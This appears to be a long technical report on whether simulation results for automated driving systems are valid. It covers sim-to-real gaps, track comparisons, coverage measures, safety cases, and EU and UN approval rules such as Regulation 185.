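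Even when a result is no longer valid, its margin, meaning how close the test came to breaking its requirement, can help engineers decide what to run first. Bombarda and colleagues had 224 tests of cruise control and lane keeping, which took 59 hours to run. All of them passed before the updates, so the researchers could not use the old verdicts to choose which tests to repeat first. They ordered the tests by margin instead, and found failures sooner than with a random order.

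They also tried leaving out the less critical tests. For some updates, this saved about 4 hours and still kept 95.6% of the tests that revealed a failure. On average across the five updates, it saved up to 3.3 hours but kept only 78.8%. Reordering the tests misses no failures if engineers eventually run the whole suite, whereas skipping tests could have missed a fifth of them. The method works best when an update preserves the relationship between old margins and new behaviour. Hauer and colleagues set much the same condition for reusing concrete scenarios.

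A developer who believes that a change has no effect can check this by rerunning a random sample of old tests. If 300 reruns all give the same verdict as before, the change has altered at most about 1% of verdicts, with 95% confidence. In a suite of 13,000 scenarios, that could still be about 130 changed verdicts. Developers can use the sample result to justify continuing their work while the full suite runs, but a release decision should wait for the full results.

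## Whether simulated results hold on the road

Different simulators can produce matching results that still differ from what happens on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this misleads engineers. A simulation that is easier than real driving misses failures the real vehicle would have, which creates false confidence and can put an unsafe vehicle on the road. A simulation can also produce failures the real vehicle would not have, and these false alarms waste time but are less dangerous.

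### Realism for a particular use

A simulator might have a brake model that closely matches a real car on dry asphalt but simulate rain only by darkening the picture. It could test whether the planner brakes early enough when another car cuts in on a dry day, but it could not test whether the cameras recognise that car through spray.

The same applies to single models. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) gives the example of a test bench with two vehicle models. The simple one merges the left and right wheels of each axle, while the more complex one keeps them separate and is slower. The simple model may be valid enough for one test case but not for another.

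Rain is hard to reproduce even in physical test facilities. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from CARISSMA, an outdoor rain facility, where a setting of 50 mm/h produced about 31 mm/h. They also cite a study in which lidar lost more of its target as artificial rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, where different nozzles had changed the size and spread of the drops. Calibrating a simulated lidar against the facility's settings would copy these errors into the model.

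Xia and colleagues judge artificial rain by its effect on the lidar as well as its intensity. They compare the sizes and speeds of the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and they compare the lidar's response with 728 recordings made in real rain.

### Sensor, vehicle, traffic and timing errors

In the example cut-in, the simulated ego vehicle needs a gap of 15.8 m and has 25 m. The table shows the gap it would need on the road if the simulator made some plausible errors.

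| Source of error | What the simulator gets wrong | Gap really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor model | The real software recognises the other car 0.3 s later | 18.8 m |
| Vehicle model | The real brakes deliver 5.5 m/s², not 6 m/s² | 16.6 m |
| Traffic model | The real driver brakes at 1 m/s² after merging | 19.3 m |
| Timing | The real control unit adds a delay of 0.1 s | 16.8 m |
| All four | | 26.0 m |

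Each error alone leaves more than 5 m to spare, but with all four together the real vehicle crashes. Adding the four increases would give only 24.1 m, which would be a pass. The errors reinforce each other because a later reaction gives the car ahead more time to slow down, and weaker brakes then take longer to close the larger speed difference.

Errors in a simulation can also cancel out at some speeds but not others. Suppose a simulated vehicle reacts 0.1 s later than the real one but brakes at 6.8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, both need almost the same gap to avoid a crash. At 20 m/s, the simulated vehicle needs 46.4 m and the real one needs 48.3 m, so a cut-in at 47 m passes in simulation but ends in a crash on the road. Comparing complete runs at 10 m/s would not reveal either error, so engineers need to check the reaction and braking models separately as well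 as together.

Researchers can separate the errors by replacing simulated parts with real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared fully simulated tests with tests of a physical vehicle in virtual surroundings, in mixed reality and in the real world. Using the physical vehicle nearly eliminated errors in steering and motion, and mixed reality also reduced perception errors. The vehicle was a small-scale model on simple tracks, so these effects may be larger or smaller for a full-size car.

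*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) suggests a sequence that works with a full-size car. Engineers first record a real drive and make the simulated car follow the same path, so that differences in driving cannot affect the comparison. They compare the raw sensor data from the two drives, then what the perception software detects in it. Finally, they let the driving software control the simulated car and compare the whole run.

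Timing needs to be measured separately. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing and scheduling delays as a separate part of the sim-to-real gap and recommends publishing their full distribution. An average can hide rare delays that matter. If one message in 100 arrives 0.3 s late, the average delay rises by only 0.003 s, but that late message means 3 m of lost distance in the cut-in.

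Most research does not examine how an error affects the test verdict. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. Reporting several kinds of measure does not by itself show which errors changed a verdict.

### Comparing trajectories

To compare a simulated trajectory with a measured one, engineers align the two records in time and convert them to the same sampling rate. A common measure of the remaining difference is the root mean square error:

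RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (simulated value − measured value)² )

The largest error and the error in the smallest gap are more useful for a safety test than RMSE or correlation. If the simulated gap between two cars is correct for nine seconds and 3 m too long in the tenth, when the cars are closest, the RMSE over the whole run is only 0.95 m. Correlation can mislead even more, because it is 1 even if the simulated gap is 3 m too long throughout.

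Aligning the records in time can also hide an error. If engineers shift the simulated record so that braking starts at the same moment in both records, the comparison no longer shows a reaction that came 0.2 s too early. They should report the shift separately, since 0.2 s corresponds to 2 m in the cut-in.

Track runs also vary, so one measured run is not enough. Ciuffo and colleagues describe statistical tests that assume the model is accurate and check whether the data contradict that assumption. With few runs, such a test is easy to pass. Suppose the simulator predicts a smallest gap of 9.2 m and three track runs give 6, 8 and 10 m. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 3 to 13 m, so any prediction in that range would pass.

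It is better to set a tolerance and require evidence that the error lies within it. With the same spread, narrowing the interval to 1 m either side of the average takes about 18 runs.

### Comparing what the software perceives

Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish explicit validation, which compares simulated sensor data with real data, from implicit validation, which compares what the perception software detects in each. How much either method can show depends on the sensor model. The simplest model outputs the true list of visible objects, so it cannot miss one. A medium-detail model adds a probability of missed and false detections, and the most detailed model calculates how light or radar waves travel through the scene.

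A common score for detections is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the simulated detection of a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is 1 m too far ahead, the score is 3.5/5.5 = 0.64. If it is 0.5 m too far to one side, the score is 1.3/2.3 = 0.57. The sideways error gets the lower score, but once the car has merged, the error along the road does more harm because the vehicle behind has a metre less to brake in than the detection indicates. Before the merge, the sideways error may matter more because it can delay recognition of the cut-in.

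A developer who checks only perception scores can miss unrealistic driving in simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) took a planner trained only on real data and tested it on images made by neural rendering, which redraws recorded scenes from new viewpoints. Between two sets of these images, the planner's score for mapping its surroundings changed little, while its planning score fell more. The paper attributes this mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar images, and still describes the rendering as good enough for approximate planning tests.

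Rendering also does not correct the simulator's other errors. *Cam2Sim* (2026) addresses the perception gap by converting recorded drives into closed-loop CARLA scenarios with redrawn camera images, but the car still brakes according to CARLA's vehicle model.

### Why average agreement can mislead

For a safety argument, the most direct comparison is between the pass/fail verdicts of simulated and real tests. Suppose an engineer has 200 pairs of simulated and real cut-ins. In 180 of them, the gap is so long or so short that the outcome is obvious, and the verdicts match. The other 20 lie within a metre of the pass/fail boundary, and the verdicts differ in 10 of these. The verdicts agree in 95% of all pairs but in only 50% of those near the boundary, which is no better than chance.

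The average error can still be zero if the simulated gap is a metre too long in some pairs and a metre too short in others. An error of that size doesn't change the result of a test passed with 9.2 m to spare, but it is large enough to change the result of the cut-in at 16 m, which the ego vehicle passed by 17 cm. Engineers should therefore choose many of their real tests from near the pass/fail boundary and report agreement there separately, with separate counts for false confidence and false alarms.

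A developer who only wants to know which of two software versions is better can tolerate a simulation error that affects both equally. But the simulated ranking may differ from the real one, which the racing paper calls a performance flip.

### Seven simulated cases on a real track

Fremont and colleagues repeated their simulated tests of a right turn with a hesitating pedestrian, using a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They had built the simulated site from lidar scans and photographs of the real one. The same driving software, Apollo 3.5, controlled both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

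The team varied when the pedestrian started walking, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The team picked seven cases to run on the track: two unsafe ones (F), three safe ones with unsafe cases nearby (M), and two safe ones surrounded by other safe cases (S).

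| Case | Smallest distance, simulated | Smallest distance, track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

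Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one collision with the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation were safe on the track. Simulation was therefore a good way to find failures, since 98% of the cases were safe and choosing among them at random would rarely have found a failure.

The result is much weaker evidence that a simulated pass is reliable. With one unsafe run in 15, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, even if all the runs were independent. The averages are also misleading, because they suggest that the simulator errs on the side of caution. In six of the seven cases, the average distance on the track was larger than the simulated one. In the seventh, M3, it was not, and in one run the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy after a simulated distance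 of 5.85 m.

M3 also had a larger simulated distance than S1, so the margin in a single run did not predict the danger. The nearby unsafe cases were a better warning. Even S1 had one run only 29 cm above the limit.

Some of the spread came from the track, where the team had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied. To remove this effect, they took measurements from four track runs and simulated each run five more times with the measured values. They then calculated the Skorokhod distance, the worst deviation between two trajectories in space or time, in metres or seconds. It was 5 to 11 between track and simulation, and 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. A measure that averages over the whole trajectory gave only 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulation. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about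 the real car.

They traced four of the six unsafe runs to the planner, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. Another came from a wrong prediction, and the collision happened because the perception system lost track of the dummy for at least a second. Planning faults like these may carry over from simulation to the track more readily than perception faults, because they depend less on how realistic the sensor data are.

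### The EU's credibility principles

Part 4 of Annex III to Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer must show that its simulation toolset is credible. The European Commission bases credibility on five properties. The last column shows how each applies to the cut-in.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks? | It covers dry motorways but not spray |
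| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce the target data? | The smallest gap is within 1 m of the measured one |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound and robust? | A shorter time step gives the same result |
| Usability | What training and experience does it take? | Users know the limits of the brake model |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the ODD and the assessment? | Engineers validated it over the system's full speed range |

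An assessor judges these properties by five factors: how the manufacturer manages the simulation, its team's experience, the description of the toolset and its limits, the origin of the data, and the work on verification, validation and uncertainty. For each factor, the assessor compares the level reached with the level required. The requirements are stricter if an error could injure people and if the decision relies heavily on the simulation.

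Management includes version control. The manufacturer must store every toolset version that produced data for certification and be able to trace the data to that version. If engineers find a fault in a brake model after approval, they can then identify which results to repeat. For models with random elements, the manufacturer must state how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly.

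The manufacturer must also justify how far the simulation may differ from reality for the purpose of the test, find the parameters that most influence the results, and calculate how uncertainty in the inputs and models affects the output. If that uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add a safety margin. For example, if the real brakes deliver between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s² and the reaction takes between 0.65 and 0.85 s, the gap needed in the cut-in is between 14.2 and 17.6 m. A simulated pass with less than 1.8 m to spare is then inconclusive, and the manufacturer needs better data or a physical test.

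All this goes into a simulation handbook for the approval authority, which may run its own physical tests and may not base approval on simulation alone.

Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the rules require more than a comparison with measurements because such comparisons have a limited scope, real data are hard to obtain, and toolsets differ too much for one set of thresholds to suit them all. The weakness of this approach is that a toolset can have good management and trained staff and still use a wrong brake model. One scoring scheme in their guidance rates six categories from 0 to 3 and reports the minimum, mean and maximum. A toolset with full marks in five categories and none in validation would have a mean of 2.5, so an assessor should look at the minimum first.

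The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change these principles. It replaces a figure and a paragraph on suppliers in other parts of Annex III, revises some definitions, and adds an annex on automated valet parking.

### Qualifying a whole test environment

On 7 October, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a more specific scheme that sets criteria and procedures for qualifying a virtual test environment, in open or closed loop. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the qualification covers the environment's performance, development and use. Researchers at the University of Warwick and the Canadian transport ministry led the work. The scheme can support evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185 but does not replace that regulation's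 requirements.

ISO/PAS 34506 does not cover the evaluation of the driving system or the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics. A qualified environment could therefore still contain two errors that cancel out in the runs used to qualify it, like the late reaction and strong brakes described earlier. Developers need to test each model separately to find such errors. They also need to qualify the environment for the tests they plan to run, since good results on a dry motorway are weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for a city at night.

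### Euro NCAP's spot checks

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, tests driver assistance such as emergency braking, not automated driving systems. Its method is still instructive because it checks simulated results with physical tests that the carmaker cannot choose. The rules are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which took effect in January 2026:

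1. The carmaker compares its simulation with its own physical tests, including the extreme corners of each grid of speeds and impact positions.
2. It simulates the grid and sends its predictions to Euro NCAP.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells of the grid at random and tests the real car in them.
4. If fewer than 75% of these tests match the simulation well enough, Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for that group of scenarios. The carmaker may then simulate again.

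The comparison aligns both runs at the start of emergency braking, then scores how well their deceleration curves match. Aligning the runs removes any timing error from the score, so a separate criterion limits that error. For a car approaching another from behind, the time to collision at which braking starts may differ by up to 0.2 s, the remaining distance by up to 1 m and the impact speed by up to 1 m/s. These limits are provisional.

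A simulation and a road test can match within these tolerances and still give different verdicts. The simulation may predict that the car stops 0.9 m short, while the real car touches the target at just under 1 m/s, and the test still counts as a match. The 75% rule is also weaker with fewer spot checks. If only 60% of all cells would match, four random checks would still meet the requirement 48% of the time, and 20 checks would meet it 13% of the time.

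Carmakers may assume "perfect perception" in these simulations, meaning that the software recognises every object once the object is where the real sensors would classify it. The simulations can therefore test when a car brakes, but not whether its camera works in low sun.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) describes how the new rating deals with such conditions. For frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the score comes from a standard range of cases, 10% from harder ones and 10% from robustness checks, which add small variations. Euro NCAP checks changes in the target's speed or path by repeating some of the track tests with those changes, and expects results at least as good as predicted. For rain, glare or an unusual target, it relies mainly on the carmaker's data from real driving.

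In the research for these checks, small changes such as traffic cones beside the road, a parked vehicle or a partly hidden pedestrian sharply reduced the braking response of some cars that had scored well in the basic test. Validating a simulation only against the basic test would not have shown whether it could reproduce these effects.

### Few and mild comparisons

Track comparisons cover only a few, mild cases. Fremont and colleagues tested seven variants of one scenario, on a site with a speed limit below 30 mph. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day to drive about 25 runs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) identifies the highly simplified surroundings as the main drawback of test tracks, and warns that small model errors can lead to large errors in the result. Simulators may therefore be least accurate in the fast,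 crowded or wet situations where developers need them most.

Engineers can avoid some of the mildness of staged tests by using soft targets, which allow real collisions, or by having a real car brake for a virtual one at speeds that would be too dangerous with a second vehicle. They can also test individual models under conditions far more extreme than those in the full scenarios they stage, for instance by measuring full braking on a wet surface without traffic. Ciuffo and colleagues consider such tests important because developers will use the complete simulation outside the range in which they compared it with reality. Such use is easier to justify with a model that represents the physics than with one fitted to a few measured curves.

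Engineers can learn more from a few real tests if they choose them well. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used the driving network's uncertainty to decide which successful simulations to repeat with a physical model car. This took about 51% less time and missed 5% of the runs with one type of failure. Because it repeats only tests that passed in simulation, the method targets failures that the simulation missed.

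Statistics can also extract more from the same tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses control variates, a classical method for correcting a small sample with the help of a large related one. Engineers simulate every real test, which gives pairs of results, and also run many further simulations. The improved estimate of the real average is

R − β(Sₚ − S)

where R is the average of the real tests, Sₚ the average of their simulated counterparts and S the average of all simulations. The factor β depends on how closely the paired results move together. Suppose the smallest gap averages 8 m in 100 real tests, 9 m in their simulated counterparts and 7.5 m in all simulations. The 100 tests were then easier than usual by 1.5 m, and with β = 1 the corrected estimate is 6.5 m.

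With the best β and a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. A correlation of 0.9 has the same effect as running about five times as many real tests, while a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to running only a third more. A constant error in the simulator does not affect the estimate, because it cancels in Sₚ − S.

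This addresses the complaint that there are too few real tests, but not the complaint that they are too mild. The formula assumes that the real tests are a random sample of the situations being assessed. If all 100 took place on a dry track at low speed, the method still applies the relationship found there to wet motorways, and the calculated variance does not show whether that relationship holds. The developer needs at least some real measurements in those conditions, or must exclude those conditions from what the simulation is meant to show.

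## Coverage, the safety case and vehicle approval

A developer can exclude wet motorways from a safety claim only after noticing that the tests did not include them. Coverage measures help here, because they show how much of the relevant range of situations a set of tests represents. The result depends on what the developer counts:

- Value coverage is the share of listed parameter values that occur in at least one test.
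- Combination coverage is the share of possible pairs, triples or larger groups of values that occur together in a test.
- ODD coverage is the share of the system's intended driving conditions that the tests include.
- Ability coverage is the share of required abilities, such as changing lanes or stopping for a pedestrian, that the vehicle has demonstrated.

A test that ends in a crash covers a situation but does not show that the ego vehicle can handle it. If the vehicle brakes safely in 1,000 different cut-ins, the tests cover many gaps and speeds but do not show that it can change lanes.

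### Every value covered, most pairs missing

Suppose a developer runs only four tests of the cut-in, which together cover four kinds of weather, four kinds of light and four types of vehicle.

| Test | Weather | Light | Vehicle that cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Car |
| 2 | Rain | Dusk | Van |
| 3 | Fog | Night, lit road | Truck |
| 4 | Snow | Night, unlit road | Motorcycle |

All 12 values occur, so value coverage is 100%, but pair coverage is only 25%. Weather and light can combine in 16 ways, as can weather and vehicle, and light and vehicle, which makes 48 possible pairs. Each test contains three of them, so the four tests cover 12. They cover only 4 of the 64 possible triples, or 6%.

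The motorcycle appears only in snow on an unlit road, so software that fails to recognise motorcycles in rain could pass all four tests. A covering array of 16 tests would include every pair but only a quarter of the triples.

### Measuring coverage of the ODD

One way to measure ODD coverage is to divide the ODD into cells:

1. List the conditions that define the ODD, such as weather, light and road type, and the values of each. ISO 34503 is an international standard for describing an ODD.
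2. Remove combinations that cannot occur.
3. Assign every valid run to a cell according to what the record shows, not what the scenario file specified.
4. Decide in advance which scenarios, and how many runs of each, a cell needs before it counts as covered.
5. Calculate the share of cells covered and the share of driving time they represent.

The last figure is coverage weighted by exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs. The table shows invented numbers for a motorway system.

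| Condition | Share of driving time | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | Yes |
| Dry, night | 20% | Yes |
| Rain, day | 12% | Yes |
| Rain, night | 6% | No |
| Fog, day | 1.5% | No |
| Fog, night | 0.5% | No |

The tests cover half the cells but 92% of the driving time. The 92% figure better reflects how much ordinary driving the tests represent, but it can make a dangerous gap look small. If the crash rate in the three untested cells is ten times as high as in the others, those cells account for 80/(92 + 80), or 47%, of all crashes, and coverage weighted by crashes is only 53%.

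According to a paper on scenario selection from the French transport ministry's mobility directorate, DGITM (2023), a scenario may be worth including regardless of how often it occurs because it is very dangerous, represents a whole family of others, or applies to several ODDs. The paper also raises the question of how results from such a short list can remain consistent with a risk estimate based on all events. The simplest answer is for developers to require the system to handle each chosen scenario, and to estimate how often it fails from separate runs weighted by exposure.

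### What full coverage can hide

A cell can count as covered even if the system would fail in most of it. For example, a developer might test the cell with gaps from 15 to 20 m and closing speeds from 10 to 15 m/s using a cut-in with a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 10.5 m/s. The example system needs 17.1 m to avoid a crash at that speed, so it passes. But at 12 m/s it needs 21 m, more than any gap in the cell. If all values in the cell are equally likely, the system would crash in about 86% of these cut-ins.

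Discretization error arises when a few points represent a continuous range. Smaller cells reduce it, but with six parameters, halving the width of every cell produces 64 times as many cells. Using small cells only near the boundary between passes and failures takes less computation.

Even with very small cells, full coverage of a list doesn't show which situations the list is missing. The three-parameter cut-in sweeps could reach 100% coverage without including a car that brakes after merging. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French study, looks for this kind of gap in the EU's list of scenarios. It identifies combinations of descriptors that have too few scenarios in the list and adds more. An important combination is high speed with an obstructed view, which leaves little time to react once the danger becomes visible. The method can find missing combinations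 of known descriptors, but not a descriptor that nobody has thought of.

Statistics can help engineers roughly estimate how much is missing. Suppose they sort 10,000 randomly recorded cut-ins into types, and 30 of the types occur exactly once. Using the standard Good–Turing method, they would estimate the chance that the next cut-in belongs to a new type as 30/10,000, or 0.3%. A fleet would initially meet about three cut-ins of new types in every thousand. The estimate works only if conditions stay the same and the engineers can tell the types apart. For example, if they sort cut-ins by vehicle type but ignore trailers, they won't count the first cut-in by a vehicle with a trailer as new.

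### From a scenario to a test case

The tests also need a consistent form before anyone can use them as evidence, and ISO has a series of standards for this. ISO 34502 gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during development, and BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* covers only motorways and similar roads. ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and extend them into test cases. It does not replace a coverage measure, because a developer can write every test case correctly and still have too few.

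### A safety argument for the cut-in

A safety case connects a claim to evidence and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Suppose the developer wants to claim that, on dry motorways, the system avoids every cut-in collision that the EU's limits require it to avoid. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², the limits apply to gaps above

v²/12 + v/4

where v is the closing speed, provided the other car was visible for long enough before it cut in.

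In the sweep with 36 gaps and 20 closing speeds, 504 of the 720 variants are above the limit. The example system starts to brake 0.75 s after the lane change ends and crashes in 87 of those 504. The claim is therefore false, however good the simulator and the coverage are.

Suppose the engineers then improve the software so that it detects the merge while the other car is still moving over and starts to brake 0.2 s after the lane change ends. The new version passes all 504 variants, but five of them by less than a metre. The smallest margin is 0.5 m, in the variant with a gap of 6 m and a closing speed of 7 m/s. If the simulated gap can be wrong by a metre, these five passes are inconclusive, so the developer needs to repeat them on a track.

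The argument could then look like this:

| Part of the argument | In the example | Toolset requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On dry motorways, the system avoids every cut-in collision that the limits require it to avoid | Parameterization, to state exactly which cut-ins the claim includes |
| Sweep results | No collision in 504 variants | Parameterization, to create the variants; controllability, to run each as specified and repeat it |
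| Criterion | The cars do not touch, and automatic checks confirm that the cut-in took place | Observability, to judge each run from its record |
| Tool credibility | On a dry track, simulated and measured gaps differ by at most 1 m | Observability, to compare the records; reuse, to confirm that the models are valid for these speeds |
| Coverage | Every grid point above the limit, but only dry roads and a car that holds its speed | Parameterization, to define the cells; observability, to assign runs to them |
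| Track checks | Ten runs of each of the five closest variants, plus some chosen at random | Controllability, to reproduce the situation; reuse, to run the same scenario on the track |
| Remaining doubt | Cars that brake after merging, unlisted situations, later software versions | Observability, to find them in service; controllability, to fork them into new tests |

Each part of the argument limits how much the others can support. If the car passes all 50 track runs of the close variants, its failure probability in those situations could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The argument also does not include a crash rate. To estimate one, the developer would have to weight the variants by how often they occur in traffic.

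The last row matters because a small change in the other car's behavior can turn a pass into a crash. With a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the new version passes with 0.7 m to spare. If the other car brakes at only 1 m/s² after merging, the system needs 12.4 m and crashes. An accurate safety case would therefore limit its claim to cars that hold their speed, or include a second sweep in which they brake. A reviewer who saw only "504 of 504 passed" would have no reason to ask for the narrower claim or the second sweep.

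### Two UN instruments and their status

Governments have agreed on international rules for arguments like this one. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, developed two versions of the rules with a shared technical basis because its members belong to two treaties.

UN Regulation 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement recognise each other's approvals, according to a law firm's article, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. The regulation has no direct legal force, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

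The parties to the 1998 Agreement established the global regulation on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides that it cannot.

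Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and would enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that does not match the treaty procedure for Regulation 185.

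### What a manufacturer has to show

When Japan's representative presented the draft rules in March, he explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The general requirement is that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and poses no unreasonable risk.

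The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for safety, how the company finds and reduces risks, and how it handles changes after release. Auditors of this system examine the company's processes rather than a particular car. A good process can catch errors in a safety case, but it can't show that a car brakes in time.

The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. The safety case combines the results into claims, arguments and evidence.

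Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's clauses on coverage. Foretellix sells coverage measurement tools, so it has an interest in a strict reading. According to the quoted clauses, the manufacturer must explain how it finds and selects scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that its coverage of the ODD was reasonable (paragraph 7.3.2.16). An annex allows coverage measurements of both the test scenarios and the abilities the vehicle demonstrates.

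Assessors then check whether the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests is enough to support the claims (paragraph 8.3.2.1.2). Suppose the ODD has 100 cells. If simulation covers 80 and road tests cover 40, with 30 covered by both, combined coverage is 90 cells. But if ten of the simulated cells involve spray that the sensor model cannot reproduce, and no road test covers them, only 80 cells have usable evidence.

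The new rules can be read to mean that a mileage total is not enough without an account of the conditions in which the vehicle drove. Foretellix's conclusion that miles driven are not evidence under these rules goes too far, because road tests are one of the required sources of evidence.

The authority can also run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission proposed in April. Under it, the assessor considers the system's ODD and safety-case claims when choosing scenarios. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and may be virtual if the scenario is within the toolchain's validated capability. In the cut-in example, an assessor could pick a gap between two grid points, have the other car brake after merging, or start the rain during the manoeuvre. Tests chosen by the assessor also make it harder for the manufacturer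 to tune the software to a known list.

A few tests cannot confirm a low failure rate. If a system fails in 2% of the situations the assessor draws from, it still has an 82% chance of passing ten independent tests. Confirmatory tests are better at exposing a false claim or a badly documented limit than at measuring risk.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British proposal, would have authorities assess a vehicle's monitoring capability before approval. This is sensible because data on near misses cannot be recovered later if the car did not record them.

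### Manufacturers choose their own targets

The rules leave many decisions to the manufacturer, including how to measure coverage and what level to aim for. The developer of the motorway system in the weather example could set a target of 90%, weight coverage by driving time and report success at 92%. If coverage were weighted by crashes, the same tests would reach 53%. A reviewer needs to ask why the developer chose its measure and whether it did so before seeing the results.

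Industry objects to the same vagueness for a different reason. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported the global regulation but criticised the January draft for giving no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient, warning that manufacturers could face an endless obligation to test. It also argued that nobody can yet measure the standard of a competent and careful driver, and recommended objective, scenario-based metrics.

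The comparison of reference drivers showed that the standard can lead to different verdicts. A July proposal for the guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), treats the competent driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. This allows for differences between countries and kinds of vehicle, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a slow reference driver. Common limits for well-understood conflicts such as cut-ins would reduce that freedom, though situations without such limits would still require judgement.

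Critics also disagree about who should review the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asked for independent review and public summaries. The Alliance replied that reviewers would need access to trade secrets, and that no country has the technical capacity for assessments as deep as those described in the draft. The draft required an independent review but, as the Alliance pointed out, did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

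The Alliance's argument about capacity is also a reason for caution under Regulation 185. An approval authority that cannot rerun the simulations or inspect individual failures has to rely on the manufacturer's summary. The confirmatory tests help, but under the draft global regulation each country could choose whether to run them.

Some of these problems may be easier to solve once authorities have reviewed real applications. According to a British paper from September, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 contains requirements without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Proposed amendments from a second phase of work are due by January 2029. The guidance document is still a draft. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by which time Regulation 185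 may already be in force.

In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance. The guidance may cover safety cases and testing methods, but because it is voluntary, it would not require anyone to submit a safety case.

### Unknown situations and the link to real crashes

A coverage target can include only situations that someone has thought of. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation is good at showing how a system responds to known triggering conditions (circumstances that can provoke unsafe behaviour), but less suited to showing that it can cope with unknown ones. The guidance concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

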